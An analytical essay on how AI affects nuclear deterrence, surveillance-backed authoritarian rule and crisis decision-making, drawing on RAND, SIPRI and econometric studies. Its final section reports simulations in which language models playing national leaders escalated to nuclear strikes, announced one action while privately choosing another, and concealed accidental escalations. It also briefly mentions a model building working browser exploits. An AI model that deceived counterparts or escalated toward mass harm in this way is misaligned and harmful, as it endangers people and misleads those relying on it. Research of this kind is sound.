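Better recognition also doesn't shorten a missile's flight, during which a launcher can keep moving. At 40 kilometres an hour, it covers almost 7 kilometres in ten minutes. According to a RAND model that Geist and Lohn describe, an attacker would need three 475-kiloton warheads with a ten-minute flight time to be confident of destroying one launcher, or five 100-kiloton warheads. For the 40 hypothetical launchers, it would need 120 of the larger warheads or 200 of the smaller ones, even if it knew where every launcher was at the start. The United States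 has enough warheads for such an attack, but the attack would clearly not be limited.

If the weapons were launched from closer, one or two nuclear cruise missiles could be enough for each launcher, and with flight times of a few minutes, even conventional weapons might be enough. The conventional case is more worrying because a threat to use conventional weapons is easier to believe. But the attacker would first have to move forces close to the patrol areas, where the defender would probably see them. Geist and Lohn say the opportunity to attack would last only minutes, which would push the attacker to act quickly and make the defender feel that it must use its missiles or lose them. They suggest that states could agree to keep such weapons a certain distance away and verify that the agreement is kept.

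At one of the RAND workshops, a group of mostly nuclear specialists concluded that AI could track an enemy's retaliatory forces. Another group, which included a prominent researcher on programs that generate fake images, disagreed because it thought the side doing the hiding could always learn to fool the software. Both groups were guessing about 2040 without a working system to test.

### Finding submarines

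A missile submarine is harder to find than a lorry because it can stay under water for months and makes very little noise. AI could help pick that noise out from the other sounds of the sea, and Maas and colleagues suggest that better and cheaper naval drones could follow submarines. *Will science and technology make the oceans transparent?* (ANU School of Cybernetics, 2020) introduced a report whose title described the task of keeping missile submarines hidden as one that "may be insuperable".

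The boldest claim so far came from China in September 2025. Army Recognition's *China Claims Artificial Intelligence Breakthrough Threatening the Stealth of US Nuclear Submarines* describes an AI system from a team under Meng Hao, chief engineer at the Helicopter Research and Development Institute. In the team's simulations, a submarine's chance of survival could fall to 5%. DW's *Could Chinese AI threaten Western submarines?* (2025) reports a detection rate of 95% and discusses whether the claim is a bluff. Even if the simulation is sound, these figures apply only if the searching forces are already in the right part of the ocean.

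In *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, Sanchez (2026) examined technologies that might expose submarines: quantum sensors, AI, sensors in space and advanced acoustics. He found that only the use of AI to process passive sonar, which listens without sending out a signal, improves detection, and that the gain is incremental. He concluded that none of these technologies is a meaningful near-term threat to submarine fleets that can hide today. Stefanick (2025) argues that navies can also use the same technologies to protect their own submarines, that protection will very likely improve faster than the threat, and that missile submarines should remain reliable for the next 20 years and beyond.

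David Stupples, an electronics engineer at City St George's, University of London, disagrees, writing that the ocean "is becoming transparent to the eyes of machines". But Sanchez's survey is better evidence than one simulation, and it allows for modest progress of the sort Stupples describes. It is less reassuring for a country whose submarines are already noisy.

The number of submarines at sea also matters. Britain's only nuclear weapons are on its submarines, and it usually has one submarine on patrol. An attacker who found that boat would have located Britain's whole nuclear force.

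### When suspicion is enough

A government that fears for its missiles may act without proof that they are vulnerable. Geist and Lohn argue that a tracking system "needs only to be perceived as capable to be destabilizing", and that one that almost works might be more dangerous than one that does. In *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, a 2020 study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues argue that a state may see a rival's investment in AI, even outside the nuclear field, as a future threat to its second-strike capability, and that this could be enough to make it adopt riskier measures.

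Russia's behaviour shows what such measures might look like. It once planned to scrap its large silo-based missiles and rely on mobile ones, but it went back to building a large silo-based missile, the Sarmat. Geist and Lohn think anxiety about American targeting caused the change. A silo is unlikely to survive a first strike, so the missile makes most sense if Russia intends to launch it while the attack is still under way. In 2015 Russian television also showed, supposedly by accident, a plan for a nuclear-powered underwater drone that would carry a huge warhead across the ocean on its own and evade American defences. The Russians probably saw the drone as a last resort for retaliation, while Western observers saw it as a doomsday weapon.

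The United States wants to be able to track the mobile missiles of smaller nuclear powers. Russia and China fear that the same technology could eventually threaten them too.

It is hard to say how much of this fear is about AI. Missile defence caused similar alarm for decades, although it never worked well enough to stop a large attack. Russia also had other reasons to worry, such as increasingly accurate American missiles, so the Kremlin might have built the same weapons without AI. A plateau in AI capability might ease some of the fear. The workshop participants agreed that the riskiest time comes just after AI makes something new possible, when nobody knows how well it works, and a plateau would give rivals years to find out.

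### Less time to decide

Suppose a missile will land 12 minutes after launch. Satellites take 2 minutes to report it, staff take 3 to check the report, and missile crews need 4 to receive an order to retaliate and launch. That leaves the leader 3 minutes to decide whether to retaliate, and a newer enemy missile that landed 3 minutes sooner would leave no time.

*Out of the Loop Again* (2025) lists hypersonic missiles, stealthy nuclear cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones as weapons that cut the time available to respond to an attack. Most of that loss comes from speed and stealth and has little to do with AI. AI becomes relevant when a government tries to cope with having less time. The government can decide to launch as soon as its sensors report an attack, or it can build a system that guarantees retaliation even if its leaders are dead.

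The Soviet Union reportedly considered a fully automatic version of such a system, nicknamed Dead Hand. According to Geist and Lohn, it instead chose Perimetr, which would pass launch authority down to field commanders and always need a human. Maas and colleagues describe Perimetr as a semi-automatic system that, when switched on in a crisis, would act if its sensors detected signs of a nuclear attack and it had lost contact with the Kremlin, though a few human operators remained part of it. Russian media say it still exists and uses some form of AI.

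AI could also give leaders more time to decide. If software halved the time for reporting and checking in the invented timetable, the leader would have 5.5 minutes instead of 3. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, worry about the pace of events before the leader has to decide. If software speeds up conventional fighting and planning, officers make more decisions with less thought, while a call between two heads of government takes about as long as before. They acknowledge that AI could also reduce the danger if its advice is reliable.

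A leader who trusts his submarines to survive has a better option. He can absorb the attack, find out what happened and retaliate a day later. Time pressure is therefore worst for countries with few or no submarines, and it would grow for everyone if submarines became easy to find.

### False and manipulated warnings

On 26 September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system falsely reported an American missile attack. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. AI could make such errors rarer. Geist and Lohn expect more reliable early warning to be one of AI's stabilising effects, and *Out of the Loop Again* adds that a system that misses fewer real attacks makes a first strike less tempting.

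The following invented figures illustrate how much that improvement might help. Both systems detect 99.9% of real attacks. The chance of a real attack is one in a million on a calm day and one in a hundred on a day of extreme crisis.

| | Older system | Better system |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a false alarm on any day | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Chance of at least one false alarm in a 30-day crisis | 3% | 0.3% |
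| Chance that an alarm on a calm day is real | 0.1% | 1% |
| Chance that an alarm on a crisis day is real | 91% | 99% |

On a calm day, a sensible leader would ignore an alarm from either system, as Petrov did. In a crisis he would have good reason to believe it, so the rare false alarm is much more dangerous then. The better system cuts that danger to a tenth if he responds to alarms as before. But if he used to act on one crisis alarm in ten and now acts on all of them because the system has such a good record, the gain disappears. Automation bias would cause this kind of change in his behavior.

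The figures are also based on mistakes that happen by chance, but an enemy can cause them on purpose. Geist and Lohn describe three methods. An attacker can break into the system and change its inputs or outputs. He can tamper with the data that the program learns from, for instance by behaving misleadingly for years. Or he can leave the program alone and change what it sees. Researchers have made changes to images that people don't notice but that cause software to put the images in whatever category the researchers chose. The nuclear equivalent might be a pattern of missile launches that the software classifies as harmless. An enemy might attack if he believed he had found such a pattern, even if he was wrong.

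A third party could also benefit. Maas and colleagues, following James Johnson's typology, call it catalytic escalation when a third party's interference sets off a nuclear war between two states. They distinguish this from inadvertent escalation, in which a state acts on wrong information, and accidental escalation, in which human and machine failures lead to a launch that nobody properly decided on. AI-generated disinformation could contribute to any of these, for example through a forged video of a general announcing mobilisation, which existing software can already make.

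Software can influence a decision without any connection to the weapons. Officers might ask a decision-support system how the enemy will react to a blockade and treat its answer like an experienced colleague's. Nobody has ever fought a nuclear exchange, so the program would have to learn from simulations and exercises, though human advisers lack real examples too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also point to worrying behaviour by language models in simulated crises. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* is less concerned, arguing that AI will mainly help people explore how a crisis might unfold while they continue to make the decisions.

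Boulanin and colleagues find it hard to imagine AI alone triggering nuclear use, and think tension between governments, poor communication and badly signalled intentions would matter as much or more. This seems right, and Petrov's case partly supports it, since the false alarm involved no AI and came at one of the worst moments of the Cold War. But a false warning could still contribute to nuclear use if it arrived when relations and communication had already broken down.

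### Conventional attacks on nuclear forces

Non-nuclear attacks can destroy part of a country's nuclear forces, as Ukrainian drones did when they hit Russia's strategic bombers in June 2025. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) warns that AI gives states with limited technology, including those without nuclear weapons, new means to disrupt a nuclear power's forces. Targets include nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the system of satellites, radars, communication links and people that warns of an attack and carries orders to the weapons.

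Geist and Lohn identify three ways such an attack could escalate. The victim might use its remaining weapons before it loses them, retaliate for an attack that failed to disarm it, or launch by accident in the confusion.

The attacker may not intend to touch nuclear forces. Suppose its drones destroy a radar that guides air defences but also watches for nuclear missiles. The attacker regards this as part of a conventional campaign, but the defender has lost part of its warning system, as it would expect to just before a nuclear strike. In the earlier sum, the defender's estimate of the chance of an attack rises sharply, perhaps enough to make striking first look better than waiting. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that small autonomous weapons can do a lot of damage without obviously crossing a nuclear red line, so neither side may know how close it is to one.

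Countries differ in how far they mix nuclear and conventional forces. Britain's NC3 supports no conventional operations, while China has land- and sea-based weapons that can serve both purposes. The United States plans to mix them more. Its strategy for connecting the command systems of all its armed services, which uses AI to sort and analyse incoming data, includes linking those systems to NC3 (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*). That may help an American commander see more, but it also gives an enemy who attacks the conventional network a good chance of hitting the nuclear one.

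Hacking could have the same effect without drones. In 2023, Maas and colleagues knew of no state that systematically used AI-enabled cyber weapons. Since then, researchers have gotten a freely downloadable model to build working attacks on Firefox. Nuclear command is much harder to reach than a browser, but it depends on systems that are easier to reach, such as the electricity grid and computers that supply intelligence.

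Even without firing, surveillance drones that loiter near missile bases for weeks may also lead the defender to conclude that they are scouting for a first strike. Maas and colleagues doubt that drone swarms alone could kill enough people in the near future to cause a global catastrophe, but they think the risk is considerably higher where military AI interacts with nuclear weapons.

### What the defender can do

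Decoys are cheap and exploit the weakest part of the tracker's method. If the country with 40 launchers adds 120 decoys that the enemy's software cannot tell from real launchers, the enemy has 160 targets. At three large warheads per target, it needs 480 warheads instead of 120. For comparison, New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads until it expired in February 2026.

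Using the same method to track every launcher makes total failure more likely for the defender, but it also helps the defender, because a trick that fools the recognition program once will probably fool it at every launcher. However, the defender can't test the trick beforehand, because the enemy's program is secret. Participants in the last RAND workshop preferred to target the enemy's sensors and communications instead, though doing so in a crisis would itself be an act of escalation.

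Dispersal helps more slowly. If the defender has 80 launchers instead of 40, an attacker with a 99% chance of destroying each one still has a 45% chance of destroying them all. The other side may also see more missiles as preparation for a first strike. A larger patrol area doesn't have this drawback, and doubling its radius quadruples the area to search. Russia has also tried hardening. According to Geist and Lohn, it plans to protect the Sarmat's silos with a system that would force incoming warheads to explode slightly too far away to destroy the silos.

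AI might also reduce tension. If each side could see the other's preparations clearly, neither could plan a surprise attack, and both might manage with fewer weapons. Geist and Lohn write that this would require all sides to have equally good intelligence, well-founded confidence in it and peaceful intentions. Boulanin and colleagues write that AI can restore a balance if the weaker side has it, but can worsen an existing imbalance if the stronger side does. The leading AI companies are in the United States and China, so Pakistan or North Korea would probably get the better tools last.

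### What would need better AI

Geist and Lohn, writing in 2018, thought that a complete stall in AI, or AI winter, would bring only minor changes to nuclear security, but that a plateau after considerable progress might create many of the same problems as continued growth. A plateau that began now would be closer to the second case, because today's language models did not exist when they wrote. They also thought that steady improvement with the techniques of 2018 might be enough to make better target recognition and analysis practical.

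| Danger | Possible with existing systems | Beyond them |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking | Faster sorting of satellite images and sonar recordings, and enough suspicion to make a rival change its forces | Following every mobile launcher and submarine without a break, which also takes better sensors and weapons close by |
| Less time to decide | Faster missiles, faster planning and automatic retaliation | Nothing essential |
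| False or manipulated warnings | Forged videos, bad advice and software that an enemy can fool | Advice reliable enough to justify the trust that officers may already place in it |
| Conventional attacks | Damage to bombers, radars, communications and power supplies | Destroying a whole nuclear arsenal within minutes |

The dangers from existing AI come mainly from mistakes and fear. A successful, deliberate disarming strike would require better technology. A plateau in AI would make such a strike less likely but wouldn't rule it out, because sensors and missiles could keep improving.

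### Promises to keep humans in control

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will stay in control of nuclear weapons use. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* lists China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States, and says India and Pakistan have issued similar statements. The other two are North Korea and Israel, and Israel has never officially admitted to having nuclear weapons.

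Pledges to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons differ in how much they cover. In a 2022 working paper described by SIPRI (2025), France, Britain and the United States promised to keep humans in control of all critical actions. An American proposal in 2023 used similar language. The Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say* reported that it covered the actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use, which include the warning and advice that come before a decision. The American and Chinese presidents made a narrower statement in November 2024, which European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* quotes as affirming human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons". Under that wording, software could detect the attack, judge the enemy's intentions and draw up the targets, as long as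 a person made the final decision.

About 60 countries endorsed human control at a conference in Seoul in September 2024. Of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, only the United States, Britain and France did so, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Responsible AI in Nuclear Domain* (2025).

These promises mostly rule out something that governments did not want anyway. Geist and Lohn observe that American and Soviet leaders jealously guarded their right to order a launch, and Maas and colleagues found few states seriously interested in handing it to a machine, although some American commentators have called for an American Dead Hand. The promises do not cover submarine tracking, shorter flight times or conventional attacks on radars. For what they do cover, Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* notes that there are "no agreed definitions,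 rules of the road, or accountability mechanisms".

The European Leadership Network proposes that, at a minimum, decision-makers should know when an assessment comes from AI, be able to challenge it, and have the authority and time to disregard it. Time is the hardest of these to guarantee because it depends on how soon an enemy's missiles would arrive.

Other governments would also need a way to check. Arms control treaties solved this for missiles with physical measurements. The Soviet Union had two missiles that looked identical from outside, and a treaty banned only one of them. Inspectors told them apart by the neutrons their warheads gave off. Fujimoto and Benz point out that nothing comparable exists for AI. An inspector could confirm that a command centre has a chair for a human officer, but could not measure how often the officer disagrees with the AI's output.

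## Statistical studies: surveillance, protest and the survival of regimes

Researchers have studied whether surveillance software reduces protest, who buys it, and whether the regimes that use it last longer. Their evidence comes from police contracts for the software, newspaper reports of protests, and the dates on which regimes fell. Arguments about deterrence cannot be checked against a record, because no country has fought a nuclear war with AI.

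### Facial recognition and unrest in China

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, asked whether facial recognition helps the Chinese government control unrest, and whether the government's demand for it helps the companies that make it. They took their data on unrest from GDELT, which uses software to extract events from news reports around the world. They found 9,267 events in China between 2014 and 2020 and assigned each one to a prefecture, the level of local government below a province. Only about a quarter were protests. The rest were demands, such as calls for a change of policy, and threats, such as to boycott.

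To measure police purchases, they searched almost 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and found 28,023 between public security bodies and companies that make facial-recognition software. In 2018, for example, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how widely a figure usually varies), police purchases of facial recognition rose by about 0.2 standard deviations over the next three months. Purchases had hardly risen before the unrest, so the police seem to have been reacting to it. They also bought more high-resolution cameras. A year after buying AI, police departments were hiring fewer people, and more of the new recruits had desk jobs. This is slight evidence that software can replace some of the officers a ruler depends on, though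 it concerns new recruits and not the size of the force.

Police buy facial recognition software where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison of prefectures could make it look as if the software caused protests. To avoid this problem, Beraja and colleagues used the weather, which affects whether people gather and which the police can't control. They took 18 daily measurements, such as rain, wind and thunder, from the weather station nearest each prefecture, and a statistical procedure picked the combinations that best predicted local unrest. The procedure could also use whether unrest had broken out elsewhere in China that day, because weather makes little difference when nobody has a reason to protest. This gave an estimate of how much unrest the conditions would normally produce in each prefecture. The researchers then checked whether the same conditions produced less unrest where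 the police already had more AI.

In a prefecture with an average amount of police AI, a shift of one standard deviation towards weather that favours unrest raised unrest by about 0.92 standard deviations. Where the police had bought one standard deviation more AI, the same shift raised unrest by about 0.69 standard deviations, so the extra software cut the effect of the weather by a quarter. The margin of error is wide, from almost no reduction to about a half, and in two of the four versions of the test the result is statistically significant only at the 10% level.

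Cutting the weather's effect on unrest by a quarter cuts unrest itself by much less than a quarter. In the model, prefectures with more software have less unrest in conditions that make it more likely and slightly more in calm conditions. Averaged over all conditions, the paper's coefficients imply that one standard deviation more police AI lowers unrest by 0.008 standard deviations, or about 0.15 events per prefecture every three months, which is 6% of the average. In the two versions that control for population, the reduction is even smaller and statistically indistinguishable from zero. However, the increase in calm conditions isn't statistically significant, and if it comes only from fitting straight lines to the data, the true average reduction is larger.

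Cameras seemed to make the software more effective. An increase of one standard deviation in both cut the weather's effect on unrest by more than half, while cameras alone had no measurable effect. But in this version of the test, prefectures with more of both also had more unrest in average weather, probably because police forces that expect unrest buy more of both.

The study's main weakness is that police purchases of AI are not random, although the weather is close to random. A police chief who buys facial recognition may also recruit informants or put pressure on employers, and these could be what keeps people at home. Beraja and colleagues ran several checks, though none would detect the use of informants. AI bought by banks, hospitals and schools did not have the same effect, so the result does not simply reflect well-run prefectures being quick to adopt new technology. Past unrest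 and local leaders' promotion prospects didn't explain the result either, and it held after controlling for police hiring.

The measure of conditions also depends on more than the weather. Weather alone predicted local unrest only weakly, and the strongest predictor combined thunder with same-day unrest elsewhere in China. Anything that makes a prefecture less responsive to unrest elsewhere could therefore be mistaken for an effect of software.

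Censorship could distort the results too, because GDELT only includes events that somebody reported. If police forces with more AI also keep protests out of the news, the study would undercount protests in the places they police. Beraja and colleagues reply that Chinese censors have generally not targeted news of local unrest. They also found similar results for protests, demands and threats, which differ in how sensitive censors consider them.

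Beraja told MIT News, in *How an “AI-tocracy” emerges*, that the evidence suggests the technology is "effective in chilling unrest". That seems a fair reading for individual prefectures on days when unrest was likely. But the paper says its findings don't show that China's political stability rests mainly on AI, and most of the unrest it counts did not threaten the Communist Party.

All the software in the study predates ChatGPT, so the results can't show what programs that read and write text add to a police force. The study is still useful for thinking about a plateau in AI, because any gains the police made came from the technology of the 2010s, and more of it worked better than less.

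### What police contracts did for the companies

Police contracts give a company money and access to data needed to train recognition software, such as street-camera video. Beraja and colleagues followed companies before and after their first police contract in a prefecture with recent unrest. Over the next two years, each company produced about 10 more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 49%. About half of the extra products were for commercial customers, such as shops. Companies whose first contract was with the police were also 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to start exporting than companies whose first contract was with another part of government. This is a large difference because very few of these companies export.

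The companies that won police contracts had not been growing faster beforehand, which supports the claim that the contracts caused the growth. Companies without contracts did not seem to lose out. But the study covers only facial recognition, so it can't show whether the contracts drew engineers and money away from other kinds of AI.

Beraja and colleagues conclude that autocracy and innovation can strengthen each other because the regime buys AI to control unrest, its purchases help companies make new products, and those products help the regime. This cycle might continue even if AI stopped improving, since companies can adapt the same recognition program to a shopping centre, a railway station or a border crossing. The number of registered products can therefore rise without any improvement in the technology. A plateau would, however, limit how much each round of the cycle could strengthen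 the regime.

### Who buys the exported systems

To study where the software goes, the same researchers built a list of international deals between 2008 and 2021 for *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025). They began with sources that the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, had gathered for a report on AI surveillance, and added deals from company websites, news reports and a financial database. They used software to find possible deals and had people check them. The final list has 1,636 deals, with sellers in 36 countries and buyers in 136.

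China sold the most, with 250 deals, but the United States was close behind with 215. Together they made less than a third of all deals. China stands out more for the number of countries it sold to, which included 83 of the 100 largest economies, compared with 57 for the United States.

| Average number of deals per buying country | Mature democracies | Weak democracies and autocracies |
|---|---|---|
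| From all sellers | 18.2 | 8.5 |
| From China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| From the United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |

Mature democracies buy more than twice as much surveillance AI as other countries, partly because they are richer. Beraja and colleagues adjusted for this by comparing trade in surveillance AI with trade in other advanced technologies, such as robots and genetic products, and by controlling for the size of each economy and the distance between buyer and seller. After these adjustments, autocracies and weak democracies were about 3 percentage points more likely than mature democracies to buy surveillance AI from a given country.

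For Chinese AI the gap was 22 points, with a wide 95% range of about 2 to 42. American sales showed no such bias, and neither did China's sales of other technologies. Chinese aid to the buyers didn't explain the gap. In *Authoritarian collaboration and repression in the digital age*, Garbe, Maerz and Freyburg look at the networks that such systems run on, and argue that the more repressive a regime is offline, the larger the share of its foreign internet investment that comes from other autocracies.

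The timing of purchases is a better clue to what buyers want. Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to buy surveillance AI from China in years when they had more domestic unrest, and their purchases hadn't been rising before the unrest. Mature democracies didn't show this pattern. The purchases also coincided with worse elections, for example ones in which the government harassed the opposition or kept it from running. It's hard to say what the AI contributed, because a frightened government might buy it and harass its opponents in the same year without one causing the other.

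The data also come largely from announcements, and companies may not announce every deal. American companies might be especially quiet about selling to dictators, but the results were very similar when Beraja and colleagues left out the United States. Counting deals gives a camera system for a bridge the same weight as one for a capital city, and the researchers knew the price of only about 5% of the deals. Some purchases have no obvious connection to politics, such as an Israeli deal that helped the Brazilian federal police seize drug smugglers' assets.

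The study is therefore good evidence that surveillance AI, even as it stood in 2021, spreads to governments likely to misuse it, but weaker evidence that the technology changes how they rule.

### Digital repression and the fall of regimes

*Digital Repression in Autocracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2020) counts the dictatorships that fell between 2001 and 2017 to find out whether such tools keep regimes in power. Its measure of digital repression combines six scores that country experts gave each government, covering censorship, monitoring and shutdowns of social media, filtering and shutdowns of the internet, and whether the state runs its own alternatives to social media. None of the six measures AI, and a government can score highly by repeatedly shutting down the internet.

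In an average year, 58% of dictatorships faced at least one protest. When a dictatorship increased its digital repression by one unit, slightly more than a standard deviation, its chance of facing a protest the next year fell by 4 to 6 percentage points. The result came from comparing each regime with itself over time, so lasting differences between countries, such as history or culture, can't explain it.

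The study's two comparisons of regime survival gave different results. When regimes were compared with each other, one more unit of digital repression went with a yearly risk of collapse about 1.3 percentage points lower, a fall of about a third from the average of 3.7%. That would raise a regime's chance of lasting 20 years from 47% to 62%, and of lasting a century from 2% to 9%. But when each regime was compared with itself over time, the effect was close to zero and not statistically significant. The difference between regimes also lost its significance under other standard statistical methods.

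The most likely reason for the disagreement is that lasting regimes can better afford the tools. The regimes in Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, China and North Korea score near the top on digital repression, and all four had been in power for decades before social media existed. Whatever kept them there, such as oil money, a disciplined party or a powerful secret police, could also explain their elaborate censorship. Frantz and colleagues adjusted for income, regime type and the state's technical capacity, but they couldn't adjust for everything that makes a regime strong.

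Money and technology only partly explain which regimes use covert digital repression. Daminov (2024), in *When Do Authoritarian Regimes Use Digital Technologies for Covert Repression?*, compared 83 non-democratic regimes and found that some technologically advanced ones rarely used it, while some less advanced ones used it much more.

The size of the effect is another reason for doubt. Protests brought down 23% of the dictatorships that fell between 2001 and 2017, and elections brought down about the same share, often after mass protests. One more unit of digital repression reduces the chance of a protest in a given year by at most about a tenth. If it also prevented a tenth of the collapses that came from protests or elections, total collapses would fall by about 5%, whereas the comparison between regimes suggests a fall of 35%. Digital repression might be better at preventing large protests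 than small ones, which would narrow the gap but seems unlikely to close it.

The comparison over time also has problems, so its result doesn't prove that the tools are useless. Only 41 regimes collapsed in the period, so a modest effect would be hard to detect. Rulers may increase repression because they are in danger, just as the Chinese police bought more software after unrest. If so, a tool that protected them would look less effective than it was.

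The public is more likely to have heard a much simpler observation from the same three researchers, reported by Democracy Digest, that the typical dictatorship ruled for about ten years between 1946 and 2000 and has ruled for nearly 25 since then. This doesn't show that digital tools were responsible. If fewer new dictatorships appear, the existing ones will be older on average, even if each is as likely to fall in a given year as before. Many of today's dictatorships also began well before the internet, so much of their long rule can't be due to it.

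These studies may also focus on the wrong opponents. Frantz and colleagues found that coups ended about a third of the regimes that fell between 1946 and 2000 but only 9% of those that fell between 2001 and 2017, so they see protest as the main danger now. Yoo and Moon (2025) argue in *Digital Repression Beyond the Masses* that studies of digital repression often overlook opposition within the elite, even though insiders remove most authoritarian leaders. They can both be right, since many coups replace the leader but leave the regime in place. But studies of censorship and street protest can't show how well a ruler can use the same tools against his own generals.

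### Sixteen years of falling scores

Freedom House, an American organisation that promotes democracy, publishes a yearly index called Freedom on the Net, which scores each country out of 100 based on 21 questions. Vesteinsson (2026), in *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet*, reports that internet freedom fell for the 16th year in a row. Between June 2025 and May 2026, conditions worsened in 16 countries and improved in 8.

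The 2026 edition covers only 38 countries because Freedom House paused its work on 34 others. It chose the 38 to represent different regions and types of government, so they are not a random sample. Sixteen consecutive falls show the direction of the trend but not its size. Still, the choice of countries in one edition is unlikely to explain such a long trend.

AI's role in these declines is much less clear. The largest fall in 2026 was in Iran, where the government killed thousands of protesters, cut off the internet for 20 days in January, and then cut most people off for about 88 days after the United States and Israel attacked in February. Russia also shut down mobile internet, including for 19 days in Moscow in March. Governments can do all of this without AI. A country's score can fall because police find a critic with face recognition or because a neighbour reports him, and the total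 doesn't distinguish between the two. AI may well have made repression easier in some of these countries, but an index of repression can't show how much less there would have been without AI.

The index can also mislead about a regime's strength. Bangladesh's score improved more than any other country's in both 2025 and 2026, because a mass uprising had removed Sheikh Hasina in August 2024. Her government had used extensive surveillance and censorship, and it cut internet connections during the uprising. A low score in her last years in power would have measured repression correctly but been a poor guide to how long she would last. Iran's record shutdown is similarly ambiguous, because a government confident of its control has less reason to cut off the whole country.

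### How far the numbers reach

Besides the fall in protests, Frantz and colleagues found that when a dictatorship increased digital repression, torture and political killings by the state tended to increase too. They found no sign that the violence came first. One explanation is that better information about opponents makes it easier to choose whom to arrest, although a crisis could also lead a government to increase every form of repression. These findings concern digital tools in general, and the Chinese study is evidence that facial recognition in particular probably deters some people from gathering.

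The evidence that AI entrenches regimes is weak. The Chinese study has no data on the fall of regimes, and the cross-national study has no measure of AI, so nobody can combine them to estimate how much longer AI keeps a regime in power. A large effect is possible, but the existing results fit a small one at least as well.

The data cover too few years to establish lock-in. Frantz and colleagues had about 1,080 years of dictatorship, counting each regime's years separately. Even if no regime had fallen in that time, they could have concluded with 95% confidence only that the yearly risk of falling was below about 0.3%. Lock-in, defined as a 95% chance of lasting three centuries, requires a yearly risk about 16 times smaller.

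## Experiments: language models and people in simulated crises

Researchers have no record of a nuclear crisis in which leaders took advice from a language model, so they simulate such crises. In some experiments, the models play the leaders. In others, people respond to an invented crisis, and researchers vary one detail, such as whether advice comes from software or a human analyst. The systems and people in these experiments are the ones that would remain if AI progress plateaued.

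### The first simulations

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, a 2024 paper by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, tested five models. In each run, one model controlled eight invented countries, each with its own identity and history, as they reacted to one another for 14 simulated days. The countries could choose from 27 actions, ranging from negotiation to starting a war. Some runs began with an invasion or a cyberattack, but all five models escalated even in runs that began calmly. The timing of escalation was unpredictable. In rare cases a country used nuclear weapons.

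Some of this escalation depended on how the researchers set up the game. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) repeated the game with two simple, non-technical changes, and escalation fell substantially.

Unlike Rivera and colleagues, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with human players in *Human vs. Machine* (2024). They ran teams of national security experts and language models through the same fictional crisis between the United States and China, in separate sessions. The game had no nuclear options. The models and the experts agreed on many choices, but the models could be more aggressive, and changes to the scenario altered the models' answers a lot. Telling the models that the simulated players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to what the models did. A general who used such a model to predict an enemy's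 behavior might therefore get the same answer for a cautious enemy as for a reckless one.

### Payne's tournament

In the most widely reported experiment, *AI Arms and Influence* (February 2026), Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The countries resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had better technology and more warheads, and the other had a much larger army and a leader described in the briefing as unpredictable.

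In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, publicly announced what it intended to do, and privately chose what it would actually do. Both sides chose at the same time. Afterwards, each saw what the other had announced and done, and remembered it in later turns.

The models chose actions from a ladder of 30 options. Eight were concessions, up to complete surrender. Another was to return all forces to their starting positions, eleven were diplomatic, economic or conventional military moves, and ten were nuclear. Payne gave every option a number but showed the models only the descriptions. The nuclear part of the ladder looked like this.

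| Value | What the country does | Nuclear attack? |
|---|---|---|
| 125 and 175 | Announces that it is considering nuclear weapons, or moves them forward | No |
| 250 | Sets off a test or a distant demonstration explosion | No |
| 350 | Aims nuclear weapons at the enemy's forces and demands withdrawal | No |
| 450, 575 and 725 | Carries out one or more limited nuclear strikes | Yes |
| 850 and 950 | Threatens the enemy's cities, or prepares a full strike as a last warning | No |
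| 1000 | Attacks the capital and population centres | Yes |

The side that went further up the ladder gained territory, and it gained more when the gap between the two choices was wider. A lead of five points won the game. The game also included accidents. Whenever a model chose an option at 125 or above, there was a 5% to 15% chance that the game would replace it with an option one to three steps higher. Only the side that had the accident knew about it. There were 46 accidents across 18 of the 21 games, and no model ever told its opponent that one had been unintended.

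Twelve games had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, after which the side with more territory won. The other nine could run for 40 turns. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 reached 450 or higher in 17% of its games and lost all four against other models. With a deadline, it reached that level in every game and won six out of eight. In a contest over mineral deposits, it was behind on the last turn, reasoned that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", and won with a limited nuclear strike. Claude won all six of its games against other models without a deadline, but only two of six with one. Payne acknowledges that the deadline games also used different scenarios, so the deadline may not be the only cause.

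No model chose any of the eight concessions. The mildest choice any model made was to return to the starting line, which accounted for about 7% of choices. Nuclear moves didn't often make the other side back down. Opponents de-escalated after 25% of actions at 125 or above. For actions at 450 or above, Payne gives 18% in one place and 14% (4 of 28) in another.

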